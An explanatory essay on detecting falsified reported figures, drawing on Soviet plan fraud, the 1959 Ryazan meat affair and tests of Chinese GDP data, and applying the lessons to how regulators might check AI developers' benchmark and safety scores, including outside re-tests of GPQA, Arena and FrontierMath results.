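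The older set came from a secret decree of 16 July 1946, which called padding a "criminal, anti-state practice" and condemned prosecutors and courts for being too lenient. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. In the first four months they convicted 242 of 249 defendants. Most offenders went to prison, and four were sentenced to death. Harrison analysed short summaries of 59 trials that the justice ministries of the Soviet republics had sent to Moscow. The campaign was tiny by Stalin's standards. In 1948 Soviet courts jailed more than 300,000 people for stealing state property.

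The other set came from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party, and a court could not try them until the party had expelled them. The commission's files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 complaints of plan fraud. Investigators considered 88 of them substantiated and rejected the other 13.

| | 59 trials | 88 party investigations |
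|---|---|---|
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average group | 3 | 5 |
| Largest group | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud, as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state | 124,000 roubles | 1.7 million roubles |
| Median loss to the state | 20,000 roubles | 329,000 roubles |
| Average private gain | 80,000 roubles | 171,000 roubles |

For comparison, the average monthly wage in the public sector was about 570 roubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. The records often left out the amounts, so the figures for fraud as a share of the plan come from only 10 trials and 29 investigations. A few very large cases pull the averages far above the medians. Even so, a typical fraud in these files was much larger than rounding 99 percent up to 100. Harrison has published the coded cases and statistical files on his *Soviet Plan Fraud* page, so other researchers can check the calculations.

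Private gains were usually smaller than the losses to the state, and most were bonuses that managers received for falsely claiming to have fulfilled the plan. Harrison found no recorded private gain in the rural schemes that joined farms and state buyers, like the one in Ovruch. The people involved seem to have acted mainly for their careers and their district's reputation. An official therefore cannot rule out distortion by showing that nobody made money from it.

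### Buyers, superiors and whistleblowers

When an enterprise padded its report, somebody was left short of goods. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of an enterprise that claims 100 tons of steel but delivers 70. The state purchaser and the factories it supplies are then 30 tons short, and all of them have reason to complain. The enterprise had to win over the buyer or hope it wouldn't notice. Buyers often agreed to sign for goods that had not arrived, to keep the goodwill of a supplier that could treat them even worse next time. These arrangements broke down when the arrears grew so large that the buyer could no longer meet its own plan.

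Meeting the plan from hidden reserves was the safest method, because it needed no help from outsiders. Harrison found only five such cases in the party files, and in each an insider had reported the manager for other offences. Similar concealment could be hard to detect in AI evaluation. Customers will find out if a developer exaggerates how well a model writes software, because they will use it for that. But they lose nothing if the developer understates how well the model could help someone build a weapon, and only a few employees may know.

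A manager's superiors were often slow to expose a fraud, because they too looked successful when the enterprises below them fulfilled the plan. In September 1943, the provincial party secretary knew about the tank factory's shortfall and told the director to make it good quietly by 5 October. Superiors were about a fifth of the people whom party investigators accused, but only 9 of the 163 defendants at the trials.

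Insiders who reported fraud could expect little protection. Soviet leaders praised them in principle, but whistleblowers usually complained to distant authorities about colleagues and immediate bosses, who were close enough to retaliate. Research by Nicholas Lampert in the 1980s found that whistleblowing brought few rewards and many penalties. A law of June 1947 made it a crime not to report certain offences, which suggests that most people preferred to keep quiet.

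The authorities usually gave light punishments to those they caught, unless a campaign was under way. Four out of five party investigations ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, such as a reprimand. The commission considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relation between the punishment and the size of the fraud or the number of people involved.

Even during the 1946–47 campaign, average sentences were about 15 months shorter in the Russian republic than elsewhere, and sentences tended to be longer further from Moscow. Harrison suggests that defendants near the centre had better connections or were more valuable to the regime, though the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. Judges also punished collusion, adding about five months to the average sentence, and a year or more to the ringleader's, for each additional defendant.

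The leniency had practical reasons. Experienced managers were scarce, and the party could rarely tell whether a manager had broken the rules for private gain or to get the job done. Superiors could also keep evidence of wrongdoing for later use, which made the manager easier to control. Punishing managers who lied about fulfilling an impossible plan risked drawing attention to whoever had set it. A government that depends on a few AI developers, or has publicly praised their safety promises, could have similar reasons to be lenient.

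### The Ryazan meat affair

At the end of 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption per head by 1965. Ryazan, a farming province southeast of Moscow under party leader Alexei Larionov, was to lead the campaign. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what followed.

Ryazan had delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its quota for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December the provincial party conference pledged 75,000. A few days later an official arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000. Larionov agreed, and on 9 January the pledge appeared on the front page of *Pravda*, the party newspaper. Khrushchev visited in February and praised it. One reason for choosing Ryazan was that it had apparently tripled its milk yields since 1953, but officials later admitted falsifying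 milk figures too. The earlier false reports had helped lead to a target the province could not meet.

By October the province no longer had enough cattle. Larionov set up a "meat commission" whose members telephoned district leaders at night to demand hundreds of tons by morning. On 16 December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Investigators later found that the true figure was about 60,000. Most of the rest came from three sources:

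- **Meat from elsewhere, 39,500 tons.** Agents bought meat and cattle in neighbouring provinces and even in Moscow's shops. This was legal, but it cost 237 million roubles and added nothing to the country's supply.
- **Cattle left on the farms, 31,200 tons.** The rules allowed farms to have thin animals weighed for the 1959 plan and then keep them for fattening. Officials counted some of these animals twice and invented others.
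- **Paper sales, at least 16,800 tons.** Shops and cooperatives sold meat back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again, with false receipts for meat that did not exist.

These and the 60,000 tons of real meat add up to 147,500 tons. The province had combined double counting, borrowing from the next year and padding in a single figure.

Several people tried to expose the fraud. When two state statisticians arrived in October 1959 to find out how 26,000 tons of meat had appeared in under ten days, Larionov demanded that Moscow recall them, and it did. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev and the control commission describing how shops and farms had exchanged papers until the plan was complete. He asked, "What about the meat? Where is the meat?" The district's party leader called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced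 Evtiukhin as a drunkard and demanded his expulsion from the party. More than 60 local officials signed a letter calling his allegations slander, and he backed down. Officials in another district answered a similar warning with a letter signed by about 60 people. Averky Aristov, a senior official in Moscow, later asked how the leadership could have disbelieved so many comrades. In both cases the signatures came from the district under suspicion, so their number was poor evidence that the warnings were false.

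Larionov had meanwhile pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. The farms were almost 350 million roubles in debt, and reports of the fraud kept reaching Moscow. Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, shortly before he was due to be dismissed. The party expelled five leading officials in Ryazan, but none of them were prosecuted. It removed many regional leaders elsewhere, and in May 1961 the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev's rivals brought up the affair when they deposed him in 1964.

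Larionov was a bully, but Gorlizki argues that fear alone can't explain the fraud in Ryazan. In Kirov, another farming province, the leader Aleksandr Pcheliakov was just as obsessed with meat and even harsher with subordinates. Kirov bought 37,000 tons of meat from the population, almost as much as Ryazan bought from outside, and ran little risk in doing so. But it reported only 3,100 tons of cattle left on farms and less than 1,000 tons of paper sales. Pcheliakov had replaced 40 district party leaders in two years, so few officials knew each other well enough to lie for one another. In Ryazan, Larionov had protected and promoted the same allies for years, and they ran all five of the districts with the most paper sales.

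Two provinces are too few to prove this explanation, and much of the testimony comes from officials who wanted to shift the blame onto a dead man. But it fits Harrison's finding that the largest frauds needed many people to cooperate. It also suggests that when a developer's evaluators, managers and outside testers all vouch for a figure, their agreement is weaker evidence if they have worked together for years and depend on one another for their next contract or promotion.

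### Does cheating stay constant?

Western economists estimating Soviet economic growth had to decide how much the padding mattered. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. He accepted that padding exaggerated the level of output, but saw no reason to think that managers cheated more in one year than in another. If they cheated equally every year, the growth rate would be about right.

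If true output rises from 100 to 104 and managers exaggerate by 10 percent in both years, they report 110 and then 114.4, which is still growth of 4 percent. But if they exaggerate by 5 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the second, reported output rises from 105 to 114.4, or about 9 percent.

The same would be true of successive AI models. If a developer inflated every model's score by the same proportion, an official could still trust the comparison between them. But the official couldn't rely on the scores to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because that depends on the level of the score.

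Gregory Grossman complained in 1960 that Nove's law occupied an "unmerited throne". He and later Shenfield suggested that managers would cheat more under more ambitious plans, because fewer of them could fulfil those plans honestly. A CIA assessment of Soviet economic data likewise gave very high production goals as the usual reason managers risked prison to manipulate their figures.

The party files support the critics, at least on whether cheating varied. Cases peaked during the war, again in 1952, and most sharply in 1960, and fell to almost nothing in between. Greater vigilance doesn't seem to explain the peaks, because investigators who were looking harder should also have picked up smaller offences, lowering the average value of a fraud. Harrison found instead that each additional case in a year went with an increase of more than 10 percent in the value of the frauds. The commission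 also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about padding in agriculture, so the last peak can't have resulted from greater vigilance.

It is less clear that ambitious plans caused all three peaks. They plainly played a part in 1960, when neighbouring Tula had an affair similar to Ryazan's, which Kometchikov describes in *Тульское «рязанское дело»*. But Harrison could not find economic conditions that explained the whole pattern, and suggests that managers also copied one another. Once a few provinces had reported implausibly large deliveries, the others looked bad if they reported honestly. Pcheliakov later said that it had been hard to hold back when other provinces were promising two or three times their plans.

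Nove may have been roughly right about long-run growth. Output counted a month early reduced the next month's total, and investigators who caught a large fraud were supposed to correct the figures. Harrison therefore thinks padding is unlikely to have distorted growth over decades, but may have distorted the figures for particular years by unknown amounts.

We can't tell from the archives how common padding was, because they contain only detected frauds. The party files hold fewer than five cases a year from a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, and nobody knows how the commission chose which complaints to investigate. Small frauds are almost entirely missing. Harrison made a rough estimate using surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating data and 34 percent to lesser malpractice. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, and the authorities caught a third of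 the major frauds, only about one minor fraud in a thousand reached the files. The estimate rests on an analogy, but it explains how the emigrants could remember mostly small lies while the archives contain mostly large ones.

Officials will have the same difficulty with AI developers. A list of exposed cases can show them which forms of distortion to look for, but not what share of honest-looking reports are false. If the number of exposed cases rises, they can use Harrison's test and check whether the cases are also becoming more serious. If so, the rise is more likely to come from more distortion than from better detection.

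## Testing a reported figure against independent evidence, with Chinese GDP as the example

An official who receives a figure needs a way to test it without the reporter's help and without waiting to see whether a whistleblower or an investigator exposes it. Economists who study Chinese GDP have used two such tests. A bunching test checks whether suspiciously many results fall just on the passing side of a target or threshold. A proxy test compares the reported figure with something that normally moves with it but the reporter doesn't control, such as electricity use or tax payments.

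### Bunching around a target

If everyone reports honestly, narrow misses should be about as common as narrow successes. To check this, an official subtracts the target from each reported result, sorts the differences into narrow intervals and counts the results in each. The counts in intervals a little further from the target show how many results would normally fall just above and just below it.

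Suppose several hundred towns report their growth, and the results closest to the target look like this:

| Reported growth minus target, in percentage points | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 21 | 22 | 6 | 38 | 22 | 23 |

The four outer intervals hold about 22 towns each, so the official would expect about 22 in each of the middle two. Instead, 6 towns narrowly missed the target, about 16 fewer than expected, and 38 narrowly met it, about 16 more. A count of 22 typically varies by about five by chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the official still can't tell which 16 of the 38 towns changed their figures.

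The method comes from accounting, where researchers noticed that companies report small profits unusually often and small losses unusually rarely. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of companies that later had to correct their earnings. The original figures bunched just above zero but the corrected ones did not, which is good evidence that bunching can reveal manipulation.

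Lv and colleagues applied the method to China. They collected the growth targets that provinces and prefecture-level cities announced each year from 2002 to 2012, and compared them with the growth figures in the following year's statistical yearbooks, not later restatements. This gave 341 results from provinces and 2,442 from cities. Cities missed their targets by a tenth of a percentage point or less in 12 cases, and met them or beat them by less than a tenth in 118. Provinces missed by two tenths or less in 4 cases, and met their targets or beat them by less than two tenths in 17.

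The city counts also give a rough idea of how many results moved. Intervals between half a point and a point above the target held about 50 results each. Compared with that, there are nearly 40 too few results just below the target and nearly 70 too many just above it. The other 30 or so extra results must have come from further away. Some cities may have missed the target by more and overstated their growth by more to reach it. Others may have beaten the target comfortably and hidden part of their growth to keep next year's target down.

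The formal test that Lv and colleagues used is better at detecting a pile-up than at measuring it. It takes the average of the two neighbouring intervals as the expected count. In the invented example, the expected count for towns that just met the target would be only 14, because one neighbour is the depleted interval, with 6 towns. The excess would then appear to be 24 towns instead of 16.

A smaller pile-up appeared at exactly one point above the target, with a gap just below it. Officials apparently preferred round numbers, which may also explain some of the pile-up at zero. The method also can't test China's national growth figure, because the country met its national target every year in the period, so there were no misses to count.

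### Real effort or false figures

A pile-up doesn't prove that anyone lied. A governor who learns in October that the province is heading for 9.9 percent growth against a target of 10 can approve more public spending before the end of the year, and the resulting growth would be real. Lv and colleagues found signs of such spending. The pile-up was clear in provinces where government consumption spending had risen most, and too weak to distinguish from chance in the rest. They found the same pattern for bank lending, which local governments could influence.

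They also tried to separate real growth from false growth by predicting each province's growth from its electricity use, freight and bank loans, and treating the unpredicted part as a measure of false reporting. The unpredicted part had a jump at zero and the predicted part had no clear one, so they concluded that officials had mainly altered the figures on paper. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the three indicators explained an average of only 9.4 percent of the variation in growth between provinces. The unpredicted part must therefore also contain a great deal of real growth that the indicators missed. In addition, an unpredicted part of zero means that growth matched the prediction, not that it matched the target.

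Bunching can therefore show that a target affected the reports, but an official needs other evidence to find out how.

### Comparing growth with light

In 2007, Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were unreliable and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. The ambassador's report became public through WikiLeaks.

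Researchers have turned this habit into a procedure. They choose a proxy, estimate how it normally moves with the reported figure among reporters they trust, and use that relation to predict what the others should have reported. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, gives a simple formula for night lights:

estimated exaggeration = reported growth − (growth in light ÷ γ)

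Here γ (gamma) is the number of percentage points light normally grows for each point of actual economic growth. Suppose γ is 1.5 and a county reports economic growth of 10 percent while its lights grow by 9 percent. The lights imply economic growth of 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 percent, so the estimated exaggeration is 4 percentage points.

Whether 4 points is suspicious depends on how closely honest counties follow the rule. If their reported growth typically differs from the prediction by 3 points in any one year, a one-year gap of 4 is unremarkable. But if the county's gap averages 4 points over nine years, chance is a poor explanation, because independent yearly errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 1 point in the average.

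Light is a very noisy proxy for GDP in small places. In Nian's data on 1,779 Chinese counties from 2005 to 2018, an extra ten percentage points of growth in light went with only about 0.2 points of extra reported GDP growth. Some of the noise comes from the satellites: older sensors couldn't tell one very bright city centre from another, light spilled into neighbouring areas, and readings changed when a new satellite took over. Regan (2025) corrects for these problems in a series covering 1992 to 2023, and finds that the corrected lights predict local development better. Even so, an official should hesitate to accuse a single county of misreporting based on one year's lights.

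The method is more convincing when applied to large groups of countries. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared democracies with autocracies, using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in night-time light, autocracies reported more growth. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent of the true rate, so an autocracy that grows by 2 percent would report about 2.7 percent.

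Martinez allowed for many differences between economies, including their structure and level of development, that could explain the gap by letting autocracies produce the same output with less light. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections, and it is hard to see why an economy's need for light would change at those times. The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2018 draft, Martinez estimated the exaggeration at between 15 and 30 percent in the most authoritarian countries. Both estimates are averages, so an official cannot use either to work out how much China in particular exaggerates.

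### Comparing growth with tax payments

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tests reported GDP against value-added tax data, which are expensive to fake. Chinese industrial companies paid this tax, mostly at 17 percent, on the difference between their sales and purchases. From 2005, a national computer network let tax officials compare each seller's records with the buyer's. Local governments had to pass most of the revenue on to the central government, so a city that invented taxable output would have owed the central government money.

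If tax rates and enforcement stay the same, revenue from this tax should grow about as fast as industrial output. Between 2009 and 2016, revenue grew about 5.3 percent a year, about 3.4 percentage points slower than reported industrial output. Industry made up roughly a third of the economy, so using the tax figure instead lowers estimated GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year. Chen and colleagues made similar corrections for wholesale and retail trade and for construction.

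As a second check, they estimated how each province's industrial output had moved with other indicators before 2008, then used that relationship to predict output in later years. The indicators included night lights, central tax revenue, electricity use, rail freight and foreign trade. They also ran a version without night lights or tax revenue, which could cover the whole period.

| Estimate | Average yearly growth, 2010–16, including inflation |
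|---|---|
| Official figure | 11.50% |
| Tax records, correcting industry only | 10.37% |
| Tax records, also correcting wholesale and retail trade | 9.96% |
| Tax records, also correcting construction | 9.65% |
| Other indicators, without lights or tax | 10.88% |

The economist David Dollar, in a comment published with the paper, noted that the two methods give different results mainly for 2010 and 2011. Official growth in those years appears 3.3 points too high when judged by the tax records, but 0.4 points too low when judged by the other indicators. China had restored tax exemptions for exporters after the 2008 financial crisis, so tax revenue may have lagged behind real output. For 2012 to 2016 the two methods give similar overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points. Dollar concluded that an overstatement of about one point a year was the robust finding. That figure is safer than the 1.8 points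 in the paper's summary, because an error in the tax data would not affect the estimate made without them.

Local officials can fake the tax proxy, but doing so is expensive. Nian describes local leaders who asked companies to pay extra "tax" and returned the money later. Wei Xiong, who also commented on the paper by Chen and colleagues, noted that several regions had admitted to inflating their tax revenue along with their GDP.

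### The dispute over China's true growth

None of this proves that China's national growth figure is wrong, because the national statistics bureau adjusts what the provinces report. It marks down their industrial output using its own data, which is why the provinces' combined GDP has exceeded the national figure by about 5 percent since the mid-2000s. Chen and colleagues think the bureau took off roughly the right amount until 2007 or 2008 and too little afterwards.

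Other researchers find little or no exaggeration in the national figure. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night lights to weight various economic indicators, and its results are consistent with growth above the official rate. Clark, Dawson and colleagues (2017) reported that their estimates for the years since 2012 were often above the official figures and never appreciably below them. Clark, Dawson and Pinkovskiy (2020) found a different fault in the official figures, which showed growth fluctuating less than it appeared to.

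The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco has tested Chinese statistics against exports to China as reported by its trading partners, which Chinese officials can't alter. Its economists' paper *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019) concluded that the statistics had broadly become more reliable. But such a test can miss a steady exaggeration. If a country reports every year's growth one point too high, a researcher who uses past reports to estimate how growth relates to trade will treat the extra point as normal. The bank acknowledged this limit in *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*, and VoxChina's *Verifying China’s COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT* describes its index as suited to short-term swings, "not systematic bias". Alec Nove's argument about equal cheating in Soviet reports raises the same problem.

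A changing economy can also produce a false alarm. Services grew from about 43 percent of Chinese GDP in 2007 to about 52 percent in 2017, and a software company needs less electricity and rail freight than a steelworks of the same value. An honest province that moved from steel to software would therefore appear to exaggerate its GDP. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting only industrial output. When they predicted total GDP instead, the apparent overstatement for 2015 rose to more than five points, and they warned that their model did not account for the growth of services.

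The evidence for exaggeration is thus much stronger for the provinces than for the country as a whole. For national growth, an overstatement of one percentage point a year between 2010 and 2016 is plausible but disputed. China's growth target of about 5 percent for 2025, set despite a long property slump and the threat of deflation, led many observers to doubt the official data again (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, 2025).

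Outsiders also need permission to make independent estimates. Eswar Prasad, an economist who took part in the discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, recalled a senior Chinese official who had calculated an alternative GDP figure and presented it to the State Council, China's cabinet. Two weeks later the national statistics bureau wrote to the official, explaining that it was illegal for any other institution to collect GDP data.

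### Had the tests flagged the places that confessed?

In 2017 and 2018 several local governments in China admitted to false figures, which gives a rare chance to check the tests themselves. The first was Liaoning, which admitted in January 2017 that it had faked economic data from 2011 to 2014 and inflated revenues by about 20 percent, according to Cai, Li and colleagues in *GDP Manipulation, Cost of Equity, and Firm Performance*. A year later, Caixin Global reported, Inner Mongolia cut its reported industrial output for 2016 by 40 percent, and Tianjin's Binhai district cut its reported GDP for the same year by 33 percent. Part of Binhai's cut came from leaving out business that locally registered companies did elsewhere.

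Bunching tests could not have identified these places, because they detect distortion in a group without showing which members are responsible. The methods that Chen and colleagues used can identify individual provinces. Of the 28 provinces they covered, Dollar counted ten whose 2015 GDP appeared at least 5 percent too high by both methods, including Liaoning and Inner Mongolia. Ten provinces picked at random would include both about one time in eight, so this is encouraging but modest support for the methods. Chen and colleagues also published after the confessions, although the data they used were older.

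The tests were less successful at measuring the size of the exaggeration:

| | Exaggeration in 2015 GDP, estimated from tax records | Drop in GDP when the province published revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Liaoning | about 9% | about 22% |
| Inner Mongolia | about 15% | about 11% |

If the revised figures are right, the tax records ranked the two provinces in the wrong order. But the confessions were self-reports too. Xiong points out that the provinces had reasons to confess to too much, because new leaders could blame their disgraced predecessors and a poorer province could ask the central government for more money.

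Tianjin was not among the ten. Its government maintained that Binhai's false figures had not affected the citywide total, so it is unclear whether the tests missed a case there or correctly found none.

Liaoning's accounts contained a warning sign before the province admitted to false reporting. Chinese provinces have no customs data on trade with one another, so they calculate net exports as the amount needed to make the accounts balance. When Liaoning cut its reported investment by about 30 percent in 2015 without a similar cut in GDP, its net exports jumped from minus 104 billion yuan to plus 304 billion. An official could have noticed this jump without satellite or tax data.

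Caixin attributes the confessions to pressure from the party's discipline inspectors and to fear that new data collection methods and a coming economic census would expose the false figures. No statistical test seems to have prompted the confessions directly.

China's economic census exposed false data in Guanghan, a city of just over 600,000 people in Sichuan province. Guanghan had reported 9 percent growth for 2018, compared with 6.6 percent nationally. In 2019 the national statistics bureau announced that the city's officials had made towns and industrial estates supply data to match a GDP total chosen in advance, as Leng recounts in *China’s economic census uncovers more fake data as officials promise ‘zero tolerance’*. Companies had falsified their revenues, payrolls and profits to fit that total, and officials had tried to stop inspectors from examining the data.

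Neither test had flagged Guanghan. Lv and colleagues' data ended in 2012. Guanghan was too small to appear separately in the provincial estimates, and its province, Sichuan, was not among the ten suspicious provinces. A check of the city's figures against its companies' accounts might also have found nothing wrong, since officials had made the accounts match.

### What could serve as a proxy for an AI safety score

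Like Chinese tax records for GDP, a good proxy for an AI safety score would move with the score when developers report honestly, and would be hard for them to change. Regulators also need to know roughly how the proxy and the score normally relate, and they do not yet have many years of past reports from which to estimate this.

Incident reports are one possible source of independent evidence. If a new model's safeguards are much stronger, as its developer reports, there should be fewer cases of serious misuse per million users. But the developer often knows the number of users better than anyone else, and under the new American state laws it also reports its own serious incidents to the government. Reports from victims, security companies and journalists are more independent, though their number also depends on how hard people look.

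User complaints are easy to collect, but they mostly cover faults that annoy users. A user may complain if the model refuses a harmless question, but someone who gets working attack software from it will not. Complaints could therefore fall while the model becomes more dangerous.

Repeat tests on the public model are the most direct check. Suppose a developer reports that its old model refused 95 percent of requests for attack software and its new one refuses 99 percent, so the share that succeed has fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent. An outside group then sends 1,000 requests of its own to each model. Its requests may be harder to refuse, so its success rates may differ from the developer's, but they should fall by a similar proportion. If 100 requests succeed with the old model and 95 with the new one, the developer should explain the discrepancy. There might be a good reason, such as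 a change to the public model since the developer's own test.

Bunching tests need far more reports than AI regulators receive. Among Lv and colleagues' 341 provincial results, only 21 fell in the two intervals next to the target. If six AI developers each filed four numerical results a year, and the same share fell close to a threshold, a regulator would need about 14 years to collect 21 such results. The developers would also have to use comparable tests and thresholds, but current laws let each company choose its own.

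A bunching test is more promising at the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, because that threshold is the same for every company. But the test needs figures from both sides, and the state laws don't require developers just below the threshold to file, so a regulator would have to collect training figures from them too. Developers could also cause bunching without misreporting anything, by stopping training just short of the threshold or improving a model until its danger score falls below the limit, much as the governor spent more to reach the growth target.

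## What re-testing has shown about AI developers' own figures

Outsiders have repeated enough of AI developers' tests to show roughly how reliable the figures are. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, they have mostly got scores similar to the developers' own. Where the scores differed widely, the developer had often tested a different version of the model from the one it released, or used different test conditions from the outsiders. Safety figures are harder to judge because outsiders have rarely repeated a developer's own safety test.

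Most of the well-documented cases date from 2025 and involve models that newer ones have replaced. They are now useful mainly as a record of what companies did when they stood to benefit from a good score.

### Scores that outsiders could reproduce

The research group Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with the scores developers had published. It used one model from each company, all released between 2023 and 2025.

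| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |

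No gap in the table is larger than the standard error, which is the typical amount by which Epoch AI's score would vary by chance. The comparison also included an eighth model, Mistral Large. Its maker had not published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the maker had endorsed.

Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, but the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points, which chance could easily produce. The comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration on this test. It could not have detected a small exaggeration, such as two added points, because only a gap of roughly four to six points would have been distinguishable from chance.

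GPQA is also an unusually risky test to cheat on. Each question has one right answer, many people have the questions, and anyone can pay to use the model, so a developer that invented a score should expect someone to notice within days. This reasoning doesn't apply to a test that only the developer can run.

The figures matched less closely in an earlier comparison. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55 percent over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings, and complained that people who run benchmarks often don't report which prompt they used or how much randomness they allowed in the answers. A ten-point gap can therefore arise without dishonesty, and an official who finds one should ask for the settings before suspecting the developer.

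### Publishing the best of several results

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 38 points should win about 55 percent of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could enter unreleased models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard under invented names and keep the results private. They counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's appeared just before it released Llama 4.

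Private testing can inflate the published score even when every vote is genuine. Each score depends partly on which people happened to vote, so a developer that tests several versions and publishes the highest score will tend to pick one that got lucky. In Singh and colleagues' notation, the expected value of the highest of N scores is greater than that of any single score, as long as N is at least 2 and the scores vary.

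They then tried this by entering the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error on the two identical entries overlapped, so it had never claimed to tell them apart. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by as much as 100 points, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimated that picking the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

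The two sides disagree less than they seem to, at least about the effect of luck. The identical entries had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good models, each measured with that error, would on average score about 20 points too high. With four times as many votes, the excess would be about 10 points, close to Arena's estimate.

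Arena and its critics still disagree about whether a developer distorts anything by picking the version that really does score best. Arena thinks not, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that the chosen version may only be the best at pleasing Arena's voters. In one experiment, they trained a model on a mixture of examples and increased the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that this was an automated test of 500 questions with no human voters. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its product.

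Llama 4 is the best-known example of how the choice of version can change a model's ranking. When Meta released the models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. That version ranked second on Arena's leaderboard, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the experimental version fell to fifth when Arena corrected for the style of the answers, which suggests that neat formatting had won it some votes.

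Meta's label was accurate, but readers could easily miss what it meant. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was not a neutral source, since he was leaving the company, but the drop from 2nd to 32nd place supports his account.

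Llama 4 Maverick is also in the table of scores that Epoch AI could reproduce. Meta published one sound figure and one misleading figure for what it called the same model, so a company's reputation is a poor substitute for checking each figure.

Arena has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the score down until it can test the released model. Arena also marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. But developers can still test several versions privately without publishing results for the ones they drop, a practice Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to forbid.

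### Testing under better conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, which created the test, ran the released version of o3 itself and published a score of about 10 percent on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025).

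Epoch AI used a newer set of 290 problems, while the earlier set had 180, and it thought OpenAI might have given the model better tools or more computing time. A TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, as saying that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Although most people remembered the score of 25, the article notes that OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found.

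ARC Prize found a similar drop on its own reasoning test. The early version of o3 scored 76 percent on a low computing setting, and the released version scored 53 percent on a medium one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

A customer who relied on the December figure of 25 percent would have overestimated what o3 could do. But for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, that figure was probably the more useful of the two, because it showed what OpenAI could already achieve with a larger model and more computing power. Someone inside the company, or a thief who stole the model, might have had access to that capability.

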